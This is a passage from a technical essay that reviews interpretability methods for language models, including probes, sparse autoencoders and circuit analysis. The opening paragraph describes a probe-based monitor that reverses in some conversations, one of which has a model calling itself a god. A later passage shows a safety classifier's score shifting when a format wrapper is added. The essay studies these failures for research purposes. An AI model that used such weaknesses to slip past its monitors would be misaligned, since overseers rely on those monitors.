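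The natural remedy, training the probe on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, gave a direction that stayed stable on opposite day but reversed in other conversations. These included one in which the model discusses its own consciousness and another in which it promotes the spiritual power of chakras and finally describes itself as a god. Answers to questions about the conversation's topic switched sides along the direction, while answers to general science questions mostly did not. Testing a monitor on general facts would therefore have missed the change. Replaying a conversation written by another model had a similar effect.

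Linear probes can also fail without an XOR or a change of role. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) points out that a concept can have its own direction without being linearly readable, because under superposition the directions of other active concepts overlap with it. The paper estimates that recovering 100 active concepts out of a million takes about 920 dimensions with a nonlinear method and about 20,000 with a linear one. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, which by this estimate is enough for the nonlinear method but not the linear one.

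A linear probe was right 83% of the time on artificial activations that combined concepts never seen together during training. A method that searches each activation vector for a few active directions reached 92% when it learned the directions from data and about 97% when it was given the true ones. The learned version lost its advantage as the number of concepts grew into the thousands. On real language models, the same method beat linear probes by only about 0.2 percentage points on average, but those tests did not hold back any combinations of concepts from training, and no public benchmark for natural text does.

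## Sparse dictionaries

An explanation built on a sparse autoencoder can lose context-dependent information at three points:

- the dictionary does not reconstruct the activations exactly
- researchers keep only a few latents, often by scoring each one separately
- they label a latent from the texts that activate it most strongly

Let Z be the full list of latent activations. Z is a function of X, and the chosen latents T are a function of Z, so the chain rule splits the gap into two parts:

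I(X;Y|T,C) = I(X;Y|Z,C) + I(Z;Y|T,C).

The term I(X;Y|Z,C) measures the information about Y that the dictionary misses, and I(Z;Y|T,C) measures the information that the selection leaves out. The label appears in neither term because it describes texts and is not computed from T. Relying on the label replaces T with a different variable, namely whether the text fits the description. That variable can carry more or less information about the output than T does.

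### What the reconstruction leaves out

Training penalises squared error, so a direction counts in proportion to its variance, regardless of how much information it carries about any output. In the example of the statement and the question, suppose the truth of the statement accounts for 0.5% of the variance of the activations. A dictionary can omit it and still explain 99.5%. Someone who has seen the question then loses 1 bit of information about the output, while someone who hasn't seen it loses none.

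A better check is to replace the activations with their reconstruction and measure how well the model still predicts text. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) reports scores between 0.969 and 0.993 on such a test for 12 ordinary sparse autoencoders trained on four language models, where 1 means the model predicts as well as it does with the original activations. The reconstructions therefore lose little on typical text, but the score is an average over tokens, so losing a detail that matters only on rare prompts hardly affects it.

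### Latents chosen one at a time

Even if a dictionary reconstructs activations perfectly, we can select the wrong latents from it. If later layers compute the XOR of two latents that behave as independent fair bits, ranking latents by individual mutual information puts both at the bottom, as does ranking them by one-latent probes. Removing one latent at a time reveals them if we record the absolute size of each change, since the signed changes average to zero.

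Latents that predict well may also have little influence. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) selected latents that predict a model's mistakes on multiple-choice questions. Intervening on them moved the margin between answers by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.146 for random active latents, and in mixed directions. After adjustment for intervention size and context, the overall difference was no longer distinguishable from zero.

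### Knockoff tests

A knockoff test checks whether a latent still has conditional relevance when all the others are known. *Panning for Gold* (2016) introduced the version in use here, which works as follows:

1. For each latent, generate an artificial copy, the knockoff, without looking at Y. Swapping any latent with its knockoff must leave the joint distribution of all latents and knockoffs unchanged.
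2. Train one predictor of Y on the latents and knockoffs together. For each latent, compute W, its importance to the predictor minus the importance of its knockoff.
3. Keep the latents whose W is at or above a threshold t.

A latent that adds nothing to the others is interchangeable with its knockoff, so its W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of latents at or below −t therefore estimates how many useless ones lie at or above t. The procedure takes the smallest t for which

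(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t)

is at most a chosen rate, and this keeps the expected share of false discoveries below that rate.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied the test to Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews with the reviews' sentiment as Y. Enkhbayar tested the 512 latents with the highest average activation from a dictionary of 32,768. With a target rate of 10%, the test kept 129 of them, about 25%. Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% "represent noise or spurious correlations".

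That conclusion doesn't follow, because two latents that are copies of each other both count as useless in this test, even if each tracks sentiment perfectly. They are weakly relevant in Kohavi and John's sense, not noise. Near-copies also make the test less sensitive. In Enkhbayar's construction, a single number sets how much every knockoff differs from its latent, and it shrinks when some combination of latents is almost redundant. The knockoffs then resemble their latents so closely that the predictor can hardly distinguish them.

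Other latents may be relevant but too weak to pass. Of the 512 values of W, 180 were zero or negative. Since useless latents fall on either side of zero equally often, there should be at most about 360 of them, which leaves about 150 that add something. The 129 that passed should include about 116 of these. Enkhbayar also describes the latents with the most negative values as misleading, but useless latents produce negative values by chance.

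This version of the test misses XOR for another reason. Enkhbayar measures importance by the size of the coefficients in a logistic regression, which cannot detect an XOR, so two latents whose XOR determined sentiment would both fail the test. The test uses the right hypothesis here, and a nonlinear predictor could detect the violation.

The guarantee may not hold for the 129 discoveries, because it assumes that the knockoffs have the right distribution. Enkhbayar generated them as if the latents were Gaussian, but real latents are never negative and many are zero on most inputs. Y was also the review's label rather than the model's output, so the experiment tests whether the label can be decoded from the latents, not whether the model uses them.

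### Labels from the strongest activations

The texts that activate a latent most strongly don't show which similar texts fail to activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for such failures without writing any labels. They gave a language model 15 texts that activate a latent, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of these also activated the latent.

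Tian and colleagues tested latents from a million-latent dictionary for Gemma 2 2B on new texts that imitated each latent's activating examples. Most fired reliably, but among 1,347 latents that an automated test rated highly interpretable, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poor imitations don't explain these failures, because human judges rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a latent "indistinguishable" from the original examples, compared with 83% of real activating texts. Average sensitivity, the share of new texts that activate a latent, also fell as dictionaries grew wider. The tests excluded rare latents and those that need a long stretch of text to fire, so the remaining sample probably favours simple ones.

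### Feature absorption

One known cause of such failures is feature absorption, where a general latent fails to fire because a more specific one fires instead. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues discovered it while studying how models represent the first letter of a word (*A is for Absorption*, 2024).

The sparsity penalty is enough to produce feature absorption. Suppose "starts with S" and "is the word short" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and the activation for "short" is their sum. If each direction has its own latent, both fire with strength 1, and the total activation that training penalises is 2. A single latent pointing halfway between them gives the same perfect reconstruction with strength √2, or about 1.41. Training therefore favours a latent for "short" that includes some of the "starts with S" direction, and a latent for "starts with S" that does not fire on "short".

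Chanin and colleagues first showed this on artificial data with four features. When the features were independent, the autoencoder recovered all four. They then changed the data so that feature 1, active on 5% of inputs, occurred only with feature 0, active on 25%. The latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present.

Whether feature 0 is present has an entropy of 0.811 bits, and a latent that tracked it properly would give all of them. The general latent, with its hole, gives 0.541 bits. The specific latent gives only 0.106 bits by itself, but it gives the remaining 0.270 bits once the general one is known, so the full code has lost nothing. But absorption has made a concept with a single direction fully readable only from two latents together. By the identity from the second section, their synergy exceeds their redundancy by 0.164 bits.

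The same thing happens in real dictionaries. In a dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, one latent fires on most words that start with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word fires instead. The "short" latent's decoder direction is about a fifth as aligned with a probe for "starts with S" as the general latent's is, but the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes about the same amount along the probe's direction. Removing the "short" latent damaged the model's ability to name the first letter more than removing any other latent did. After Chanin and colleagues took the probe's direction out of the "short" latent, removing that latent had no significant effect.

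They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their count is conservative because it includes only cases where the general latents don't activate at all and one specific latent clearly dominates. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for sparse autoencoders, also counts partial absorption, because it scores absorption by the share of a concept's direction that the absorbing latents carry.

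The main remedy for absorption so far is the Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, which must reconstruct the activations from its first few latents alone, then from a longer list that includes them, and so on. This pushes general concepts into the early latents. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that it avoided absorption on artificial data where an ordinary sparse autoencoder did not. But the short lists are in effect narrow dictionaries, and *Feature Hedging* (2025) found that narrow dictionaries mix correlated features into one latent. Matryoshka autoencoders that gave the short lists somewhat less weight in training did better on several benchmark tests than either the standard Matryoshka version or an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

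### Do the effects of latents add up?

Even with well-behaved latents, an explanation that lists their separate effects assumes that these effects add. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, tested this assumption directly:

1. Take the 16 most active latents at one token position of a prompt.
2. Keep a random subset S of them and subtract the contributions of the others. Leave the rest of the activation alone, including the part the dictionary failed to reconstruct.
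3. Run the remaining layers and record a number g(S) for the output, such as how strongly the model prefers the correct verb form.
4. Repeat this for 384 subsets. Fit an additive model, a constant plus one effect for each latent kept, on 256 of them and test it on the other 128.

The additivity residual is the share of g(S)'s variance that the best additive model does not explain. For two latents, it is 0 if the output is their sum, ⅓ if it is their AND, and 1 if it is their XOR. The residual measures interaction rather than synergy, so the sum scores 0.

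Ma and colleagues tested three models (Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B) on six behaviours, including copying a name, recalling a fact and choosing a pronoun. Across these 18 settings, the median residual ranged from 0.015 to 0.082, so the additive model explained more than 90% of the variance for a typical prompt in every setting. It also put the held-out subsets in nearly the right order. The rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs, which they call rank fidelity, averaged 0.9782. Adding a term for each pair of latents raised the average to 0.9959, with gains in all 18 settings. The same number of random three-way terms did less well in every setting, so the gain doesn't come simply from having more terms.

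Additive accounts often did well here, which counts against the view that single-latent explanations generally fail. To test whether this depends on the dictionary or whether any set of directions would do as well, Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 contributions with random mixtures of them. The mixtures span the same directions and have the same sum, and removing a random subset of them changes the activation by the same squared distance on average. The dictionary's latents had a lower median residual than the mixtures in all 18 settings. For verb agreement in Mistral, the medians were 0.0218 for the latents and 0.1196 for the mixtures. In some settings the difference was tiny, as in Mistral's number comparisons (0.0646 against 0.0656). Random mixtures are also a weak baseline, since nobody would propose them as features.

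Some of the additivity does not come from the dictionary. A smooth function is nearly linear over short distances, and when Ma and colleagues halved the contributions they removed, the additivity residual fell in eight of nine settings. For fact recall in Mistral, the residual also fell from 0.266 at layer 8 to 0.055 at layer 24. The random mixtures showed a similar decline with depth in most comparisons, which suggests that effects add better at later layers partly because less computation remains. Across six dictionaries for the same layer of Gemma 3 1B, prompts with a higher additivity residual had more errors in the predicted direction of an effect, but prompts with a higher reconstruction error did not.

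Effects were much less additive for steering, where researchers add directions to a model's activations to change its behavior. Ma and colleagues took 16 published steering directions for Llama 3.1 8B, each at a different layer, and measured the model's accuracy on 1,400 exam questions under 1,024 combinations of the directions.

| Measure | Additive model | With pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Rank fidelity, latents in 18 settings | 0.9782 | 0.9959 |
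| Rank fidelity, steering | 0.5874 | 0.7790 |
| Unexplained variance, steering | 0.642 | 0.389 |

Pairs helped overall but lowered rank fidelity in four of the 14 subject areas. Steering is probably harder to predict because a direction added at layer 12 changes the computation that a direction at layer 20 then acts on, and because accuracy changes only when an answer flips. Effects that add up on a finer scale therefore may not add up when measured by the number of correct answers.

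The favourable results are limited mainly because the test varies the latents within one prompt and never varies the prompt itself. In the example of the statement and the question, the effect of a latent for the statement's truth can be additive on each prompt, with a residual of zero, and still reverse when the question changes. A low residual therefore doesn't show that a latent has the same effect in every context.

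Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the prompt and found that, in all 27 dictionaries they examined, irrelevant context or a format wrapper around a request produced stronger recurring changes in the latents than small local edits. They then used a fixed linear classifier that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe from the latents. A latent's contribution to the change in the classifier's score is its coefficient times the change in its activation, so a latent with a large coefficient contributes little if its activation barely changes. Mei and Ma compared latents that repeatedly responded to a kind of prompt change with others that had similar coefficients. The responsive latents contributed 0.240 on average in Gemma 3 4B, against 0.022 for the others, and 0.370 against 0.022 in Llama 3.1 8B.

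Which latents mattered also depended on the kind of change. Twenty latents selected for the change under test accounted for 43% of the total contribution in Gemma and 56% in Llama, compared with 33% and 44% for latents selected for a different kind of change. A short list compiled from one kind of prompt is therefore less complete for another, although it still transfers reasonably well. Because the classifier is linear, this experiment shows how the latents' activations depend on context but cannot show interactions between latents.

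### Product terms in the decoder

An ordinary decoder gives each latent one fixed direction. To represent "Starbucks", the dictionary must either have a separate latent for it or add up "star" and "coffee", which looks the same as a text that merely mentions both. PolySAE, the method of Koromilas and colleagues, keeps the ordinary encoder but lets the decoder multiply latents:

x̂ = b + Σ zᵢaᵢ + λ₂ Σ zᵢzⱼbᵢⱼ + λ₃ Σ zᵢzⱼzₖcᵢⱼₖ.

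Here x̂ is the reconstructed activation vector, zᵢ is the activation of latent i, and aᵢ is its usual direction. The decoder uses the vector bᵢⱼ only when latents i and j are both active, and cᵢⱼₖ only when i, j and k are all active. With 16,384 latents there are 134 million pairs, so the decoder builds all the pair and triple directions from a small shared set. For GPT-2 Small this adds about 3% to the number of parameters.

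Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAE with ordinary dictionaries on four models, using three ways of enforcing sparsity. They classified texts by topic, language, sentiment and similar properties from a single latent. Averaged over the 12 comparisons, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 74.7 for PolySAE and 66.4 for ordinary dictionaries. When the classifier used five latents, PolySAE's lead shrank from 8.3 points to about 5.5. PolySAE therefore seems to concentrate information in single latents that ordinary dictionaries spread over several, which is useful for anyone reading latents one at a time.

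The version with products had higher reconstruction error than the ordinary version in seven comparisons and lower error in three. There is therefore little sign that additive decoders were failing to reconstruct much of the activations because they lacked products.

The drawback is that a latent no longer has one meaning that we can look up, because its contribution depends on which other latents are active. With 64 active latents, there are 2,016 pairs and 41,664 triples to consider for every token. Koromilas and colleagues had a language model rate 70,000 pairs with a noticeable product term for how well the product matched the combined meaning of its two latents. The model gave a high score to 8,550 pairs (12%), which makes those combinations readable but leaves many product terms without a good explanation.

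PolySAE's directions also steered GPT-2 towards combined concepts better than an ordinary dictionary's did, for 21 of 27 concepts. Adding the directions for "canada" and "oil", for example, made GPT-2 name the Keystone XL pipeline. The experiment added only the two latents' own directions, aᵢ and aⱼ, so it is evidence that PolySAE learns better single directions, but not that its product terms have the intended effect. The product terms also describe only how latents combine in one layer's activations. If a later layer computes the XOR of two latents, the decoder doesn't need a product term for it, so PolySAE doesn't reveal the interaction.

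### Features with more than one dimension

A dictionary can also split a feature that needs more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2025) defines a multidimensional feature as reducible if some rotation and shift separates it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude could be independent parts, and dog breeds could be parts that never occur together. A feature that can't be separated this way is irreducible.

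They searched for such features by grouping latents with similar decoder directions, because a sparse autoencoder tends to cover a curved shape with many overlapping latents. In GPT-2 they found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. The two axes of the weekday circle's plane share at least about 0.95 bits of mutual information however the plane is rotated, so they are far from independent.

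If the 12 months are spaced evenly around a circle, a single direction is not enough to identify every month. Identifying a month takes 3.58 bits, but the horizontal position gives only 2.75, because five pairs of months share the same horizontal position and differ only in their vertical position.

Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to complete prompts like "Two days from Monday is". Engels and colleagues swapped in another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer.

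The weekday task is similar to XOR. If durations of one to seven days are equally likely, the starting day alone gives no information about the correct answer, but it gives all 2.81 bits once the duration is known. A search for latents that predict the answer would therefore miss the starting day, no matter how cleanly the model represents it. Engels and colleagues found the circle because their search used the geometry of the dictionary rather than the answer.

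It is unclear how common these features are. The three circles ranked in the top 30 of 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents on a combined irreducibility score, but few of the other high-scoring groups had an obvious interpretation. Engels and colleagues could not tell whether irreducible features are rare, have more than two dimensions, or go undetected by their method. To allow for such features, *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) builds dictionaries from small subspaces instead of single directions.

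## Circuit explanations

Circuit explanations describe which components produce a behaviour, whereas probes and dictionaries describe what activations contain. Researchers therefore test circuit explanations by intervening on components. Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by replacing its activations with zeros or with their average over many prompts. Activation patching replaces them with activations from another prompt. The result of either intervention depends on the state of the rest of the network, which is the context C in these experiments.

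*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends patching between two prompts that differ in one respect. If we patch activations from "The Louvre is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in", we find components that deal with the landmark but not those that only track the prompt's language, because both prompts are in English.

Patching can go in either direction. Noising runs the model on a clean prompt, where it shows the behaviour, and patches in activations from a corrupted prompt, where it doesn't. This finds components necessary to keep the behaviour. Denoising runs the model on the corrupted prompt and patches in activations from the clean one. This finds components sufficient to restore the behaviour.

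### Two gates and two starting points

Let A and B be two components, each equal to 1 when its activation is clean and 0 when its activation is corrupted. Noising A measures Y(1,1) − Y(0,1), and denoising A measures Y(1,0) − Y(0,0).

| Output | Effect of A, starting from (1,1) | Effect of A, starting from (0,0) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A or B | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| A + B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
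| A xor B | −1 | 1 | −2 |

The last column is the first effect minus the second, the same interaction formula we used earlier for two bits. Noising and denoising therefore give the same effect for A only if A and B don't interact.

A search that removes one component at a time from the clean run finds both parts of an AND but neither part of an OR. Restoring one component at a time in the corrupted run gives the opposite result. Whether a pair counts as an AND or an OR depends on which prompt we call clean, because swapping the prompts turns one gate into the other. If the output needs any two of three components, neither search finds any of them, because removing one from the clean run leaves two, and restoring one in the corrupted run isn't enough.

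Denoising can also miss components that work in sequence. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit in which an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words to predict "Prize". Noising finds the head, the neuron and both words' embeddings, but denoising one component at a time finds only the neuron, because its clean activation already includes the effect of everything before it.

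### Backup heads and self-repair

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reported the first known case of such an OR in a language model. The paper examines how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit it describes contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Three of these, the name movers, copy the correct name to the output.

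Wang and colleagues measured the difference between the logits of the two names (a logit is the score a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities). Removing all three name mover heads reduced this difference by only 5%, because other heads then copied the name. They labelled the eight most influential of these heads backup name movers.

This led them to define a test of completeness. Let F(M) be the average logit difference for the whole model and F(C) the same for the circuit alone (in this formula, C is the circuit). A complete circuit should respond like the model when the same components K are missing from both, so

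|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small for every choice of K. With K empty, the circuit reached 87% of the model's logit difference of 3.56. There are about 67 million subsets of 26 heads, so Wang and colleagues tried a sample. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small differences. A search for bad cases found subsets with a difference of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's full score.

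McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model. They compared a component's direct effect, measured with all other components held at their original activations, with its total effect, measured with later components free to respond. After they ablated an attention layer in the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70% of the resulting drop in the leading token's logit. Later attention layers contributed more to that logit, and some MLPs that normally lower it did so less. The compensation occurred even though the model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Wang and colleagues had guessed that dropout causes backups.

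Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads on ordinary text in several models. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have repaired 0.3. Repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and some predictions improved when a head was removed.

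Part of this repair is a side effect of the experiment. The model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before computing the logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves the other contributions larger. This rescaling offset roughly 30% of the removed head's direct effect.

Another cause is erasure, in which a later component cancels part of an earlier one. In Rushing and Nanda's example, an early component P adds some amount to a logit, say 1, and a later component N reads P and subtracts 0.7. The logit then depends on what we remove and whether N can respond:

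| Experiment | Logit |
|---|---|
| nothing removed | 0.3 |
| N removed | 1 |
| P removed, N free to respond | 0 |
| P removed, N held at −0.7 | −0.7 |
| both removed | 0 |

If N can respond to the removal of P, the interaction is 0.3 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −0.7. If we hold N fixed, it is 0.3 − 1 + 0.7 + 0 = 0. The two contributions are therefore additive, and the apparent interaction arises because removing P also changes N.

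Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair generally works this way, through counterweights that already oppose a signal in the intact model. They tested four models on judging statements true or false, a task in which one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect. Instead of deleting this signal, they varied its strength λ from its normal value of 1, through 0, to a fully reversed −1. They then measured the contribution E of later neurons and other directions. A backup that switches on would stay flat and then rise, whereas a counterweight should follow a straight line,

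E(λ) = own + γλ,

with a negative slope γ. Of 81 directions, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the response at two others fairly well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. This supports a smooth response but doesn't exclude other smooth curves. In the indirect-object task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the line, all as counterweights. *Copy Suppression*, an earlier study of that task, gives a smaller role to opposing heads: *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair to two of them and describes a different mechanism for the backups.

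*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) also suggests that counterweights are only part of the explanation. It separates the release of opposition from another response by later components and from the effect of normalisation. When ten heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, the other response supplied 0.51 of the 0.97 logits of repair. When twenty or more were removed, it was at least twice as large as the release of opposition.

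Later layers also oppose earlier ones when nothing has been removed. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other in five of seven model families. Doubling one layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly. GPT-2 didn't show this pattern, so the pattern can't explain GPT-2's backup heads.

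Whatever the mechanism, we can find backups by measuring how ablation effects change once other components are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) removes the three name movers, then ranks every other head by how much its own ablation effect grows. This ranking placed a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best ranking from the intact model. Removing three other heads instead did similar damage, but the figure fell to about 40%, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) likewise found that compensation in a vision model depended on what the removed block computed, not on the size of the disturbance.

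Gong and colleagues also prove that no score based on a component's activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone in the intact model can always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Adding the heads they found to a circuit without backups reduced its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24.

Ablating a single head can also leave an answer unchanged when heads neither back each other up nor interact in their effect on the logits. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) removed heads that favour a vision-language model's prior knowledge over the picture. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing 21 such heads together changed many answers, and in 85.5% of these cases removing any one head alone was not enough. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%. Single ablations still lowered the margin between the answers by 0.2 to 1.7 logits, so several small effects may add up to flip the answer.

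### Sorting edges into gates

ACDC, the automated search in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), starts at the output and works backwards through the connections, or edges, between components. It permanently removes each edge whose removal has little effect. When either of two edges is enough on its own (an OR), ACDC removes the first one it tests and then has to keep the second, so the circuit depends on the order of the tests.

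Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use the difference between noising and denoising to classify edges. They run both searches and compare the results:

- an edge found only by noising belongs to an AND gate
- an edge found only by denoising belongs to an OR gate
- an edge found by both belongs to an adder, in which the contributions sum

The labels were tested on the indirect-object task by removing one or two edges leading into the same component. For AND gates, removing two edges did about as much damage as removing one. For OR gates, removing one edge did little damage. For adders, removing a second edge added considerably to the damage.

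The main test of completeness removes the whole circuit from GPT-2 Small and measures how much performance falls. If the circuit includes only half of an OR, the other half keeps working after the removal. Across three tasks and circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges, removing the circuits from the combined search lowered performance more than removing noising-only circuits of the same size. The combined circuits also varied less between repeated searches. With one search method and circuits of 5,000 edges, two noising-only circuits for the indirect-object task differed on average by about 510 more edges than two combined circuits did.

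Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the combined circuits were not clearly better at reproducing the model's behaviour. We would expect this, because one edge of an OR gate is enough as long as nothing else is missing. The combined circuits have an advantage only when someone removes components.

The gate labels also depend on the search method, since one method found nearly equal numbers of ANDs, ORs and adders, and another found mostly adders. Chen and colleagues assume that noising and denoising should keep equal numbers of edges, because otherwise some adders look like ANDs or ORs. The scheme also has no XOR label. Both noising and denoising detect an XOR, as the table of gates shows, so the method would label it an adder. A joint ablation would reveal the mistake, because removing both inputs of an XOR returns the output to its original value.

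### One prompt at a time

Anthropic introduced attribution graphs in 2025 to trace how a model produces one answer to one prompt. The method first replaces the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a sparse dictionary whose features read the residual stream at one layer and predict the MLP outputs at that layer and later ones. For the chosen prompt, correction terms make up the difference between the predicted and real outputs.

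The method then freezes the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values on that prompt, so each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, the tokens and the correction terms. Each contribution becomes an edge in the graph, and researchers remove the weak edges to make it readable.

Patrawala and colleagues point out that a feature writing to several layers can represent both a layer's contribution and the next layer's correction of it, an advantage over dictionaries trained on one layer.

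A graph for one prompt also avoids errors that come from averaging over prompts. In the example of the statement and the question, the effect of the feature for the statement's truth on "yes" reverses when the question changes, so it averages to zero. A separate graph for each prompt would show a strong effect.

The context problem returns when we join the graphs. Averaging the edges cancels the effect again. If we keep every edge, the feature supports both "yes" and "no", and the joined graph doesn't show when each applies. To fix this, we would have to condition each edge on the question, which would make the explanation joint.

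The frozen attention patterns can also hide the context. Suppose a model answers the earlier questions about two shops by attending to the shop named in the question. The graph for a question about the first shop shows a path from that shop's status to the answer, but not why the model attended there, because the attention pattern is fixed. That path would be wrong for a question about the second shop.

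Even on a single prompt, the edges don't distinguish AND from OR. Suppose a feature adds two inputs, each equal to 1, subtracts a threshold, and is active if the result is positive. Both edges have a weight of 1 whatever the threshold is. With a threshold of 1.5, removing either input switches the feature off, as in an AND, while with a threshold of 0.5, the feature stays on when only one input is removed, as in an OR. Researchers therefore still need to remove the inputs, both separately and together.

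### How many joint effects are there?

Ten inputs have 1,023 non-empty subsets, so a full list of joint effects quickly becomes impractical. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, argue that trained networks need only a few of them. They use Harsanyi interactions, a quantity from game theory that assigns an effect to every set of inputs, such as words or image regions. Let v(R) be the network's output when only the inputs in R are visible and baseline values mask the rest. The effect of a set S is

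I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|R|) [v(R) − v(∅)],

where the sum runs over every subset R of S, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. For a single input, this is the change when we reveal it. For two inputs, it is the interaction from the table of gates. For a larger set, it is whatever the set adds beyond the effects of all its smaller subsets.

The network's exact output for a masked input equals v(∅) plus the effects of every set of visible inputs. This holds for any function. The further claim about networks is that most of these effects are close to zero. In one network that classifies three-dimensional shapes, the combination of a motorbike's light and front wheel had an effect between 1.72 and 1.96 on each of five motorbikes.

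Ren and colleagues prove that only relatively few effects are large under three conditions:

- no set with more than some number M of inputs has an effect
- the network's average confidence rises as more of the input becomes visible
- confidence does not fall too sharply when part of the input is masked

The result would make joint explanations feasible. With 100 inputs there are about 10³⁰ possible sets, but only 166,750 have at most three members, and by the theorem, few of the permitted effects are large. The same formula applies to components. Gong and colleagues use it to show that the change in a head's effect after the name movers are removed equals the sum of all its interactions with them. They measure this sum with two additional runs per head, without listing its terms.

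Ma and colleagues' pairwise models of sets of 16 latents also support the case. They predicted the output well with 137 coefficients, while a full list of joint effects has 65,536.

The first condition is the hardest to accept. Ren and colleagues defend it by arguing that a network is unlikely to learn an AND of 100 inputs, because masking any one of them would make it fail. But an OR also produces high-order effects. Every nonempty set of its inputs has an effect of +1 if the set's size is odd and −1 if it is even, so an OR of ten inputs produces 1,023 equally large effects. This OR would still work if any one input were masked, and it satisfies the other two conditions.

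If we start from the full input and measure the effect of *removing* sets of inputs, the same OR has only one effect, which belongs to all ten inputs together. The number of effects we need depends on the starting state, as it did for noising and denoising. Ren and colleagues report that high-order effects were usually close to zero in three language models, which suggests that wide ORs among words are uncommon in the texts they tested. However, they tested inputs, so the result may not hold for attention heads, which are the known backups.

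Each list of effects also describes only one input and its masked versions. Changing "true" to "false" in a question creates a new input rather than a masked version, and the new input can have a different list. Ren and colleagues cite evidence that inputs of the same category share many of their large effects. But if the lists differ a lot across categories, a general account could be long even though each list is short.

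### What a circuit claim should state

A circuit claim should begin with the contexts in which researchers tested it, including the prompts, the replacement activations, the starting state, and whether later components could respond. Wang and colleagues used 15 sentence templates and replaced activations with averages over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. The averages keep whatever is constant in those sentences, such as their grammar, so the experiments can't find components that supply it. In new sentences that also repeated the correct name, GPT-2 Small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, versus 0.7% in the original sentences. Wang and colleagues say their analysis doesn't fully explain these cases.

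Researchers making the claim should also report which components they removed together, how they chose them, and the worst result. If Wang and colleagues had reported only random subsets and whole classes of heads, their circuit would have looked complete. Testing every pair of the 26 heads would take 325 joint ablations, and every triple another 2,600. Neither set of tests would find a backup among the other 118 heads, so some tests have to include components outside the circuit.

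A circuit explanation should specify which interactions it leaves out. Wang and colleagues focused on attention heads and left the MLPs intact in their main experiments. In early tests, removing any single MLP after the first layer did little damage, but removing all of them made the model unable to do the task. The 26 heads are therefore a circuit for this task only when the MLPs are intact, and any interactions between the heads and the MLPs remain untested.
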